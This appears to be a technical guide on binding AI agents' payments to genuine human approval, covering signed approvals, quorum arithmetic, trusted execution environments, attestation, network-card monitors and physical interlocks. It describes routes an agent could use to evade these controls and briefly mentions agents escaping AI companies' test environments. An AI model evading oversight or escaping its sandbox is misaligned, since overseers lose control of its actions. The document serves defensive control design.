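The rule is weaker for the treasury department's bulk file, because the regulation ties the code for a batch only to the total amount and the specified payees. If the file contains 48,200 euros for one supplier and 1,000 for another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. The company's own approval should therefore cover the digest of the whole file. The regulation also allows banks to skip this authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national authority considers them at least as secure, so a company should ask its bank which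 payment routes apply dynamic linking.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) adds payment details to a WebAuthn signature. A bank using WebAuthn alone would have to put those details into the challenge, a value meant to prevent replay. It would also have to invent its own format, and WebAuthn would not require the browser to show the details to the customer.

With Secure Payment Confirmation, the shop's website passes the payment details to the browser. The browser displays them in its own window, which a malicious page cannot bypass, and the customer agrees and uses her passkey. The passkey signs the total, the payment card or account and, if the browser displayed them, the payee's name and web address. The bank then has to compare each signed value with the one it expects. If a dishonest shop tells the bank $482 but the browser $48.20, the customer agrees to $48.20, the signed total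 does not match the bank's record, and the payment should fail.

Because passkeys can sync between devices, the draft also lets the browser create an additional key that stays on one device and signs the same details. The bank can then tell whether the customer is using a device it has seen before.

StandICT.eu, a European project on standards, describes the technology as a way to satisfy the dynamic linking rule. The technology is less suitable for supplier invoices, because the signed payment details have no field for the payee's account number. If someone replaces account 4417 with 9082, the supplier's name and the total stay the same, and the manager sees nothing wrong. The bank can link the challenge to an account number in its own records, but that does not help the manager notice a false one.

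Availability is limited too. The July 2026 version is still a draft, and Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* page lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

The browser is also part of the trusted computing base. For automated testing, the draft defines a mode in which the browser simulates a user accepting the payment window. This mode is a reason for the manager not to approve payments in a browser that an AI agent can operate.

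### The approval flow of IBM, Auth0 and Yubico

IBM describes a product that combines many of these parts for AI agents. When an agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes an action, a policy engine checks whether it needs a person's approval. Routine actions go ahead. For the others, software from the identity company Auth0 sends the approver a request over a separate channel, using a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The request contains details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also tap a YubiKey, a security key made by Yubico.

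The arrangement is better than a button in the agent's chat window because the request goes directly to the approver and malicious software cannot tap the key. Separating routine from risky actions also means fewer prompts. Gervais adds that records should distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that went ahead under an earlier policy, because labeling both "human-approved" is misleading.

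Under W3C's WebAuthn definitions, a tap alone does not verify the user. The system would also need a PIN or a fingerprint to support IBM's claim that the tap provides clear proof that a specific, verified human authorised the action. A Yubico product manager goes further in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, arguing that the tap creates a signature "mathematically bound to that specific approval request". This can be true if the service links the signed challenge to one canonical payment and the enforcement point checks that link. But a standard security key has no screen, so the approver reads the payment on a phone or laptop, and the key signs whatever that device sends it.

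A buyer should ask which data the signature covers, which program turns that data into the words on the screen, and whether the system that moves the money checks the signature. If only the agent platform checks it, a program with the bank credentials can pay without anyone tapping the key. An approval screen that names only "Vendor X" is also too vague, because it omits the account that will receive the $500,000. Both descriptions come from companies with products to sell, and neither reports any attack tests.

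### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that released money only after several people had signed with hardware devices. The signers used a web application from another company, Safe, to prepare and review transactions.

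Sygnia, a security firm Bybit hired to investigate, found that attackers had altered Safe's application, but found no sign that they had broken into Bybit's own systems. Safe traced the alteration to a developer's compromised computer. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets because the application showed them one, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

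The signatures were genuine and the quorum was complete, so the wallet correctly enforced its rule and released what the signers had unknowingly approved. Neither non-exportable keys nor a comparison of digests would have stopped the attackers, because they did not need to steal the signers' keys or alter the transaction after it was signed.

A hardware device with its own screen lets its owner catch such a substitution only if the owner can understand what the screen shows. Cryptocurrency devices often display a complicated transaction as a long string of characters, and people get used to approving strings they cannot read. A payment is easier to display, because the payee, account number, amount and currency fit on a small screen. The finance manager's device should take these details from the data it is about to sign and refuse any payment it cannot decode. It should not accept a description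 from the payment service, since an intruder there could send the description "48,200 to account 4417" with data that pays account 9082.

Gervais similarly recommends that approval screens in general show any explanation the agent gives for recommending a payment separately from the payment's details.

### How much a second approver adds

Companies often respond to the risk of a mistaken approval by requiring more approvers. Suppose each of three approvers wrongly approves 2 per cent of bad requests, and their mistakes are independent. With p = 0.02, the chance that at least two of them approve a bad request is

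3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.001184,

or about 0.12 per cent. That is roughly a seventeenth of one approver's error rate.

Now suppose that for 1 per cent of bad requests, an intruder controls the web page that all three approvers use and deceives them all. These requests always pass. The other 99 per cent pass at the earlier rate, so the quorum passes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001184, or about 1.1 per cent, of bad requests. This is more than nine times the earlier rate.

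The table compares other rules under the same assumptions. In the last row, the controller uses a separate display that the intruder does not control, and every payment needs approval from her and one of the other two.

| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent mistakes | Bad requests approved, 1% deceive everyone on the shared display |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 2% | 2.98% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 1.12% |
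| Three of three | 0.0008% | 1.00% |
| Controller plus one other | 0.08% | 0.10% |

Adding a third approver to the existing two hardly helps when the shared display is the main danger. Giving the controller a separate display helps a great deal, but only if the rule requires her approval. Under an ordinary two-of-three rule, the other two approvers could see a false page on the shared display and release the payment without her.

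For the payment company, the bank's own app could be the separate display. It shows the instruction the bank has received, even if the company's approval page shows something different. The controller can compare the account number in the app with the one in the supplier's contract. If she compared it with the one on the company's approval page instead, the two approvers would again depend on the same source.

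Two approvers can also make the same mistake without any attack. The second may see that the manager has already approved and assume that she checked the details. Suppose a request needs both approvals, and each person alone would wrongly approve 2 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.04 per cent of bad requests get through. If seeing the first approval raises the second person's error rate to 20 per cent, 0.4 per cent get through. The company can reduce this effect by hiding each person's answer until both have responded.

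Larger quorums also delay good payments. If each approver has a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, a two-of-three quorum is complete by then 97.2 per cent of the time, and a three-of-three quorum 72.9 per cent. If the controller must be one of the two approvers, the two-of-three figure falls to 89.1 per cent, so she needs a deputy who also has a separate display.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system before the organisation using it acts on the match. Such a system might compare faces in a crowd against a database. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The rule does not cover other approvals,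 such as supplier payments. An amending law has postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, in line with the new dates for high-risk systems that The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The word "separately" matters when designing a quorum, because two officers who look at the same cropped photograph and the same confidence score check little more than one would.

### Replacing a lost key

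The manager will eventually lose her security key, and the procedure for replacing it can undo the protection the key gave. If the help desk registers a new key for anyone who phones and sounds like her, a thief can get one and approve payments with valid signatures.

NIST recommends that people have at least two separate ways to log in, so that losing one does not force them to recover the account. When a new login method is added, the system must notify the account holder through a channel independent of that transaction. It must also require a login with an existing method at the strongest level the account has, or at the new method's level if that is lower. This leaves a gap when the first security key is enrolled. If the manager's account has only a password, a thief who has that password could add his own key and appear to have a strong login. The company should therefore register her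 first key in person, before it lets the account approve payments.

W3C also warns websites not to rely solely on a key's first report that it has verified its user by PIN or fingerprint. The website should ask for another, equally strong proof of identity, because someone who has picked up a key with no PIN could otherwise set one and appear to be its owner.

If the manager loses her key, she can usually use a second one kept in the company safe. If both are lost, another approver can confirm her identity in person, and the company can wait a day before letting the replacement key approve payments above $10,000, so that the notice has time to reach the real manager. The other two approvers can still form a quorum during that day unless the company requires her approval.

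## Running the gate in a trusted execution environment

When the payment service runs on an ordinary server, an HSM can refuse to sign without the approvers' signatures, but other checks, such as matching the invoice to a purchase order or adding up the day's payments, run in software that the server's administrator can change. If a cloud provider operates the machine, its staff can change that software too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can protect the whole payment service from both the administrator and the provider's staff, and remote attestation lets the company check that the right program is running there.

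### From loaded code to a released key

Before deployment, the company builds the payment service into a fixed image and computes the image's hash. It gives this expected value to a key service, which holds the private key that the bank accepts for payments. When the payment service starts, the following happens:

1. The host machine loads the image into the TEE. The hardware hashes the image and stores the result, called the measurement, where the host's software cannot change it.
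2. The payment service starts and creates a key pair. The private half stays inside the TEE.
3. The payment service asks for the bank key, and the key service replies with a nonce.
4. The payment service passes the nonce and its public key to the hardware, which signs an attestation document containing both of them and the measurement.
5. The key service verifies the signature through certificates that lead back to the hardware's maker. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the measurement equals the expected value.
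6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the bank key under the public key in the document and sends it. Only the program that created the key pair can decrypt it.

Suppose an administrator edits the payment service so that it skips the approval check for one supplier. She can load the edited program, and the hardware will sign a genuine attestation document for it, but the key service won't release the bank key because the program's measurement doesn't match the real program's. She can't reuse yesterday's document from the real program because it contains an old nonce. Anjuna, which sells software for these environments, recommends a nonce for this reason. If she passed on a fresh document from the real program, the key service would encrypt the bank key so that only that program could decrypt it.

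Releasing the key only after these checks pass makes attestation a gate. Without the key, the edited program cannot sign a payment that the bank will accept, even if nobody is monitoring the attestation documents. If every copy of the payment service already had the bank key and the company only collected those documents on a dashboard, the edited program could pay the supplier before anyone noticed the wrong measurement.

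Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such an arrangement for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that run alongside a customer's rented server. In AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the customer can make the expected measurement a condition for using a key. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, KMS then denies a request if it lacks a valid attestation document or if the measurement differs. AWS says that for operations that return secret data, KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the document.

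The condition covers five operations, including decrypting data and generating keys, but not signing. The company therefore cannot keep the bank key in KMS and use the condition to restrict signing to the attested payment service. It could instead encrypt the bank key with a KMS key and let the attested service decrypt it at start-up. The bank key would then be in the enclave's memory, and KMS would not be involved in individual payments, so the program in the enclave would have to check every approval token itself. An HSM that verifies approvals for each signature protects the key better because the key never leaves the HSM, but the enclave can run a larger program that also checks invoices and spending limits.

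Whoever can edit the KMS key's policy can add another program's measurement. An older rule in the same policy may also let an administrator decrypt the bank key without attestation. The company should remove such rules and give control of the policy to people who do not run the payment servers. If the bank wanted to check the attestation itself, it would have to build its own verifier, since outside services must implement their own policies and checks, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*.

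### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement describes the program when it loads. If the payment service later reads its $10,000 threshold from a settings file, someone can raise the threshold to $100,000 without changing the measurement. The company can put the threshold and the approvers' public keys in the image, or have the service accept only settings that two approvers have signed.

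An intruder who takes over the running service through a flaw in its code does not change the launch measurement either. The hardware will keep signing documents with the expected value, and the service already has the bank key.

The list of used nonces is another weak point, because it is usually stored on a disk that the host controls, and attestation does not stop the host from restoring an older copy. The host can also start two copies of the payment service. Both have the expected measurement and receive the bank key, so one approval token can release two payments if each copy keeps its own list. To prevent this, the company needs to keep the list somewhere the host cannot roll it back, perhaps with a different provider, or have the bank reject repeated payment references.

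A token's expiry time gives no protection if the host can set the clock back. The host can also stop the payment service, which delays payments but does not release any.

### What each kind of environment still trusts

Some TEEs protect part of a program, and others protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A cloud provider normally controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host.

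| Environment | What it isolates | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process enclave, such as Intel's SGX | Selected code and data within one application | The processor and its firmware; the code inside the enclave |
| Confidential virtual machine, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | The processor and its firmware; the operating system and every program inside the virtual machine |
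| AWS Nitro Enclave | A separate environment beside a rented server | AWS's hypervisor and hardware; the operating system and programs inside the enclave |

A process enclave has the smallest trusted computing base, but developers have to write or adapt the application for it, while a confidential virtual machine can run existing software with few changes. Intel is dropping its enclaves (SGX) in favor of confidential virtual machines (TDX). According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, though Intel will provide security updates into the early 2030s. A company building a new gate on Intel servers would probably choose TDX. It should then strip the virtual machine's operating system down to what the payment service needs, because a flaw in a forgotten remote-login program would expose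 the bank key.

Nitro Enclaves suit a company that worries about its own administrators but trusts AWS. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) states that its system depends on trusting AWS's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the enclave's keys. If the company also uses KMS, AWS runs the machine, vouches for the program and releases the key. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to keep out the cloud provider as well, and the company relies on Intel or AMD for that protection.

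### Proving that a check ran

Jin and colleagues wanted users of an AI agent to be able to check that it runs the guardrail its developer advertises. The guardrail is an open-source program that screens the agent's answers or tool calls, while the developer keeps the agent's instructions secret.

In their system, a wrapper program containing the guardrail loads first, and the platform measures it. The developer's agent loads afterwards. When the agent gives a response r to an input x, the wrapper computes

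d = Hash(x, r)

and requests an attestation document containing d and the measurement. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes d from the messages and compares both with the document. In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail 10 times, a byte of the document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time, as it should.

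A bank could ask for similar evidence with each large payment. The digest would cover the approval token and the exact bank instruction, so the bank could confirm that the expected payment service had processed the approval before sending the instruction.

The researchers ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a Nitro Enclave, with GPT-5.1 as its model, and compared it with an ordinary server.

| Task | Ordinary server | Nitro Enclave | Added time |
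|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the fact test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation document took another 97.8 ms, and verifying it took 5.1 ms. Jin and colleagues attribute the overhead of 25 to 38 per cent to encryption and to the network proxies that connect the enclave to the outside. The percentages are rough, because response times varied widely and the agent called its models over the internet. A payment service that uses no language model would make fewer internet calls. If it needs attestation only to obtain the bank key, the 98 ms delay occurs once per start rather than once per payment.

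The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, while a small server that could run the agent without an enclave cost $0.0104. The price is about 18.5 times as high mainly because the enclave keeps its whole operating system and all its software in memory. The difference is about $133 over a 730-hour month. A company that already rents a large server for its payment service would pay less extra.

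Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 59 per cent of the items it flagged were unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find answers that get past it. Similarly, if a payment service ignores the currency column, attestation would prove only that the faulty comparison ran as written.

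The private agent could also bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text prompts, not executable code. The payment company can avoid the problem by running its agent outside the TEE, since only the payment service has to run inside it.

### How recent an attestation must be

A company might check a service's attestation when connecting and then use the connection for hours, during which the provider could replace the program at the other end. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. These services often use OAuth, a standard for giving one program access to another. An OAuth token establishes that the caller may use the service, but it doesn't identify the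 program that will carry out the call.

Their design adds a lease, a short-lived signed token much like the approval token for invoice 7731. The lease also names the program that must carry out the call and limits how old its attestation may be. A gate in front of the tool performs these checks in order:

1. The OAuth token is valid for this service.
2. The lease has a valid signature, has not expired and names the current policy versions.
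3. The sender has the private key that matches the lease.
4. The attestation result is recent enough and names the same program as the lease.
5. Nobody is reusing the lease against its rules.
6. The tool, its target and its parameters are within the lease's limits, as are any other services that the call will use.

In the published algorithm, the gate then runs the tool before marking a single-use lease as consumed. That order would be dangerous for payments, because a crash between the two steps would leave the lease usable. A payment gate should mark the lease first, as Wang's prototype does with its passes.

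Ding and colleagues compared five modes on six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool, running steps in the wrong order or changing the meaning of a streamed request. They ran each scenario ten times in each mode.

| Mode | What it checks | Misuse blocked | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | The caller's access | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation on connection | Access, and the program's state once at the start | 0% | 17.30 ms |
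| Stateful rules | The details and order of calls, but neither the sender's key nor the program | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived token with limits on the call, but no recent attestation | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | All the lease's conditions | 100% | 15.34 ms |

All five modes allowed every legitimate task. The full design's 95th-percentile latency was 3.14 ms (25.7 per cent) higher than with OAuth alone. Each percentile comes from only 40 requests, so a couple of slow ones could change it noticeably.

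More importantly, the main tests simulated the attestation, as well as OAuth and the sender's proof of key possession, so the extra 3 ms excludes the time real hardware would take. In a separate test, the researchers connected the gate to a real login server and a software version of a TPM. This showed that the parts work together, but it didn't measure how fast they would run in production. The researchers also assumed that nobody can reach the tool without passing the gate, which the payment company would have to ensure itself.

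The complete design blocked all 190 attacks in this test. Removing only the age limit on attestations let 20 attacks through, and removing only the sender's proof of key possession let another 20 through. Turning off attestation and the check on the program's identity together let 30 through.

The researchers then varied the age limit, which they call the freshness window, and tried to replace the program between the check and the call.

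| Maximum age of the attestation | Substitutions blocked |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 100% |
| 500 ms | 60% |
| 5 seconds | 0% |

These results depend on how quickly the substitution happens in the test. An attacker who replaced the program within 20 ms of the check might get past even the 50 ms window. Real hardware may also be too slow for such a short window. Jin and colleagues measured 98 ms to create one attestation document on Nitro, so the document would already be too old on arrival if its age counted from the request. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) measured about 4 ms on Intel's TDX, which would fit within the window.

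The payment company can mostly avoid this race by releasing the bank key only into the measured program. A substitute program does not inherit the key and has to request it with its own measurement. But if the company withdraws a version of the payment service because of a flaw, copies already running still have the key. The company can limit this by registering a new bank key for each version and asking the bank to cancel the old one.

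### A monitor and its records inside the TEE

KNOX puts an entire AI agent and its monitor in a TEE. It is a prototype for regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where authorities are expected under the EU AI Act to let companies test AI systems before release. A planner first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls. The agent that carries out the plan may then read hostile text, but a reference monitor blocks any call whose hash doesn't match that of the next call on the list. Operating system filters restrict what the tools can do.

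For every call, the monitor adds an entry to a record that auditors can check later. Each entry i has a hash mᵢ of its contents and a sequence number seqᵢ, and the monitor computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ),

where H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. Because each value depends on the one before, deleting, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value. Anyone could compute a consistent chain for invented entries, so the hardware also signs the final value. A payment service could keep its receipts in the same way, and an administrator could not quietly delete the one for invoice 7731 after the hardware had signed the chain.

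Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1 per cent for KNOX. This is compatible with the 25 to 38 per cent for Proof-of-Guardrail, because the KNOX figure excludes the overhead of running in a TEE, which they estimate at under 7 per cent from earlier benchmarks. The KNOX figure is also a percentage of model runs that lasted from several seconds to several minutes. Of the four kinds of check, the one with the most overhead added 30 to 53 ms for record-keeping and attestation. The same delay would be a much larger percentage of a payment check that takes 10 ms.

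KNOX saves time by creating a signing key inside the TEE and having the hardware attest to that key. Each later signature takes about 0.1 ms instead of 4 ms. The payment service could sign its receipts this way without needing a new hardware attestation for each one.

The monitor caught every tool call that departed from the plan, but it could not detect what a tool did once it was running. In a test with 100 forbidden system operations, the monitor alone prevented 74, and the monitor combined with the operating system's filters prevented all 100. The attestation does not directly prove that those filters were in place, so the researchers suggest adding them to the measurements in future work.

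The monitor also used a language model to judge whether disclosures of personal data were lawful, and this part was less reliable. With one of the three agents tested, it blocked only 81.8 per cent of the unlawful disclosures. Running the model in a TEE protects it from tampering but does not make its decisions more accurate.

### Catena's policy at the signing layer

Catena, which sells software that lets AI agents move money, says in *Binding Policy to Money* that it now checks policy inside a TEE at signing, using technology from its partner Turnkey. The policy can restrict which accounts and counterparties an agent may use, limit how much it may send and how often, and require a person's approval for certain payments. Catena previously checked these rules only when defining the agent's permissions and in its own application.

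Catena says that neither the agent nor Catena can move money alone, and that no money can move without the approvals the customer requires. If that is true, a customer would not have to trust Catena's application or its staff. Putting the check beside the signing key is sound because an agent that bypasses the application still cannot sign.

However, this is the vendor's own account, and it includes no measurements or attack tests. It also omits the type of TEE and who can change the policy. A customer should ask whether it can verify the attestation itself, which measurement to expect, and whether Catena and Turnkey could together install a program with different rules. Catena also claims that breaking a rule "isn't possible in the first place", which is too strong for any system that relies on current TEEs.

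### Attacks that the makers exclude

Intel and AMD publish threat models stating which attackers their products are meant to stop. These models generally cover hostile software on the host machine, but they exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware. Cloud customers may assume that their protection extends to physical attacks.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which describes how they broke the protection of current Intel and AMD servers with a device placed on the connection between processor and memory. Nvidia's protected graphics processors are also affected because, as SecurityWeek reports, their attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are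 outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel still maintains in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope.

The DDRop attack, from September 2026, requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to install a device costing under $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack can make a processor accept outdated memory contents as current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestations, while the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. No simple software patch can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD again replied that physical access puts the attack outside their threat models.

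AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for another physical attack as an extra layer of defence, even though AMD considers the attack out of scope.

Side channels are a less clear-cut exclusion. A side channel reveals secrets indirectly, for example through a program's timing or pattern of memory use, and a hostile host may be able to observe these without opening the machine. After researchers published such an attack on TDX, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advised developers to prevent it in the software inside the TEE. AMD's *SNPeek* describes similar findings about SEV-SNP as known, documented and out of scope. The payment company is therefore responsible for this protection and should at least use a cryptographic library whose timing and memory use do not depend on the bank key.

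### Attacks that the makers have to fix

Other attacks use only the host's own software, a threat these products are supposed to resist. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, affected AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a malicious host could run its own code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD had issued updates for its main server processors in 2025.

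In April 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD attestations. It relied on altered start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model explicitly treats as untrusted because cloud providers control it, according to Tom's Hardware.

Two more attacks on AMD processors followed in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a host could use Skyfall to read secrets from a protected virtual machine, and that in a test these included a disk-encryption key. Mior could also change the virtual machine's memory and make a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless one. The researchers tested Mior on one Zen 5 processor and think two earlier generations may be affected.

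AMD dated its firmware fix for Mior to August but planned to give server makers the complete platform update only in December. A customer who depends on that update may have to run systems with a publicly known flaw for weeks. The payment company should decide in advance whether to stop large payments during such a gap or rely on the bank's separate authorisation. Its key service should also refuse attestations from firmware older than a set minimum version.

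Another weakness is in the connection to the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client could verify genuine software and still have its connection diverted to a compromised machine, because the attestation identified the software but not the server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

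### What a broken TEE means for the payment gate

An attacker who can read the TEE's memory can copy the bank key and make payments without any approval until the bank cancels the key.

Forged attestations can be worse, because they defeat the key service's check. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker might obtain a key by forging an attestation on his own machine, without touching the company's server. The company should therefore accept attestations only from known machines in data centres it has chosen. This would exclude all other machines, but it would not stop an attacker who controls one of the known ones.

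If an attacker can make old memory look current, a used approval may appear unused. This is another reason to have the bank reject repeated payment references.

The company can limit all three kinds of damage by keeping one necessary condition outside the TEE, such as the bank's own requirement that the finance manager authorise payments above $10,000. An attacker who steals the payment service's key still cannot release the $48,200. The bank could also cap the total of smaller payments, which would limit how much the attacker could take without the finance manager's authorisation.

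With that arrangement, a TEE in a guarded data centre is a useful barrier against the company's administrators and, on patched machines, against much of what a hostile host can do. It is much weaker in a server owned by the party the gate is meant to restrain, because that party has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

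## Gates on separate hardware and physical interlocks

A payment service in a TEE still shares a processor with software that may be hostile, and attacks such as StackWarp exploited this sharing. The company can instead put the enforcement point on a device with its own processor, memory and software. If the agent's server cannot load programs onto that device or change its settings, an agent that gains administrator access to the server still cannot edit the check.

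The protected action has to pass through the device, though. Suppose a box on the payment server's network cable blocks every bank instruction that lacks a valid approval token. If the server also has a wireless card, the agent can bypass the box by sending the instruction wirelessly. The company could remove the card and look for other connections, but it is safer to keep the bank key inside the box as well, so that the bank rejects instructions sent by any other route.

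It also matters who can update the box. If one login system controls both the server and the box, an intruder with an administrator's password can change both.

### A network processor with its own software

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system, so it can inspect or block traffic between a server and the network without relying on the server's software. NVIDIA says its BlueField DPUs keep enforcing rules even after an intruder has taken over the server.

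This separation depends on how the company sets up the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for the earlier BlueField-3, uses a "zero-trust" mode that prevents the server's administrator from managing the card from the server. According to the guide, managing many cards can become complex and error-prone without good provisioning software. That software is then part of the trusted computing base, because whoever controls it can remove a rule from every card at once.

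Sentry is NVIDIA's monitoring and enforcement software for the newer BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) launched it in September alongside the OpenShell sandbox, citing the agents that had escaped from AI companies' test environments. Sentry is part of a reference design and needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). In that design, the agents run on the server's main processor, and BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model.

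*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* describes Sentry's two main parts. DOCA Tower is a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic and compares its requests with the operator's rules. DOCA Argus reads the server's memory to check which programs are running and whether they match approved versions.

Sentry controls the path to the model, so it can cut an agent off from further model output. But a script the agent has already started doesn't need the model and could still contact the bank. To gate payments, the company would also have to route its bank traffic through the card and have Tower or another program on the card check the approval token for each large payment.

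Argus doesn't depend on any monitoring program on the server, but the server's operating system controls the memory that Argus reads. An intruder who controls the operating system may therefore be able to make that memory look normal. If the payment service runs in a TEE, Argus normally can't read its memory, because a TEE keeps other devices out. Argus is better used as an alarm than as the condition for releasing money.

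Servers in AI data centres often have additional network cards, which could let traffic bypass the DPU. To prevent this, NVIDIA connects its ConnectX-9 cards directly to BlueField-4, which configures them without the server's main processor. Stored data can also take other routes. DOCA Vault, another part of NVIDIA's security software, checks access to files, and the storage company MinIO announced that it would use Vault to protect S3, a common way of storing data as objects rather than files. But Lockwood, who helped design the storage company VAST's arrangement for BlueField-4, points out that Vault handles only file traffic and does not support S3. A customer who relied on MinIO's announcement could have believed that Vault protected their S3 traffic when it didn't.

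NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary. Quarantine can limit further damage, but it does not make an approval binding if the payment has already left. NVIDIA quotes a speed of 800 gigabits per second for enforcing network and file rules. A link at that speed carries 100 megabytes in a millisecond, enough for 50,000 payment instructions of two kilobytes each. The gate therefore has to hold each instruction until the check is complete, as a proxy can.

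NVIDIA also claims that BlueField-4 can detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the server. IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) repeats NVIDIA's claim that Sentry increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20 per cent. Both figures are the vendor's own and concern speed and capacity, not resistance to attack. The GitHub experiment that Biometric Update reported tested OpenShell's policy checks, so it provides no evidence about Sentry.

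No independent attack test of Sentry appears to have been published by late October 2026. Tetrate, which sells software based on the same open-source proxy as Tower, measured the proxy's speed on BlueField-3 with and without hardware encryption. It used the same rules in both runs and did not test whether anyone could get around them. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them, and considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably stop unwanted behaviour. Using one supplier also means that one faulty or malicious update could affect both.

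### One-way links and switched connections

A one-way link, often called a data diode, is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nobody can reverse it by changing a setting, because it has no hardware for sending data back.

The payment company could protect its receipts by sending each one from the payment service across such a link to an archive that only adds records and has no command for deleting them. An intruder on the payment service could then send false receipts but could not erase the genuine one for invoice 7731. An intruder who took over the archive could not use the link to attack the payment service.

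Most network protocols rely on replies, so the company would need special software at each end. The payment service could not detect lost receipts, so it could number the receipts and send each one several times. The archive would raise an alarm if number 313 arrived without number 312.

A one-way link is much less useful for the payments themselves, because it has to let the agent send requests to the bank, including any with a false account number.

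A switched connection joins two machines only while a physical switch is closed. Suppose the finance manager has to turn a key to connect the payment server to the bank, and the connection stays up for two minutes. She may intend to release only the payment for invoice 7731, but turning the key lets the server send any payment during that time. A program that sends ten a second could send 1,200 before the switch opens again.

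Switches are better suited to rare operations in which one person controls everything on the connection. The company could keep a backup disk disconnected except during a supervised backup, so an agent that erased the working database could not also erase the backup. It could also require someone to hold down a button on the gate itself while installing new software on it. The switch should spring open when released, which breaks the circuit and blocks the operation, so the gate fails closed.

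### Interlocks that cut power or motion

An interlock keeps a machine from acting unless a physical condition holds. On an industrial press, the motor's power may run through a relay whose control circuit passes through a switch on the guard door and an emergency stop button. The motor can run only if

command = on, door = closed, and emergency stop = released.

The control software can stop the press at any time, but it cannot start the press while the door is open. The motor's relay needs a steady current to stay closed, so a broken wire stops the motor.

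Cutting power is safe only if the machine is safe without it. For example, a crane holding a load needs a brake that clamps when the power fails.

Some rules are too complicated for a few switches to enforce, such as one that slows a robot arm when a person comes within two metres. A safety controller is a small separate computer that handles such rules with its own sensors and program. It often has two channels that check each other, and it cuts the power if they disagree. Its program is small enough for people to examine closely, and the agent directing the robot has no connection through which to change it.

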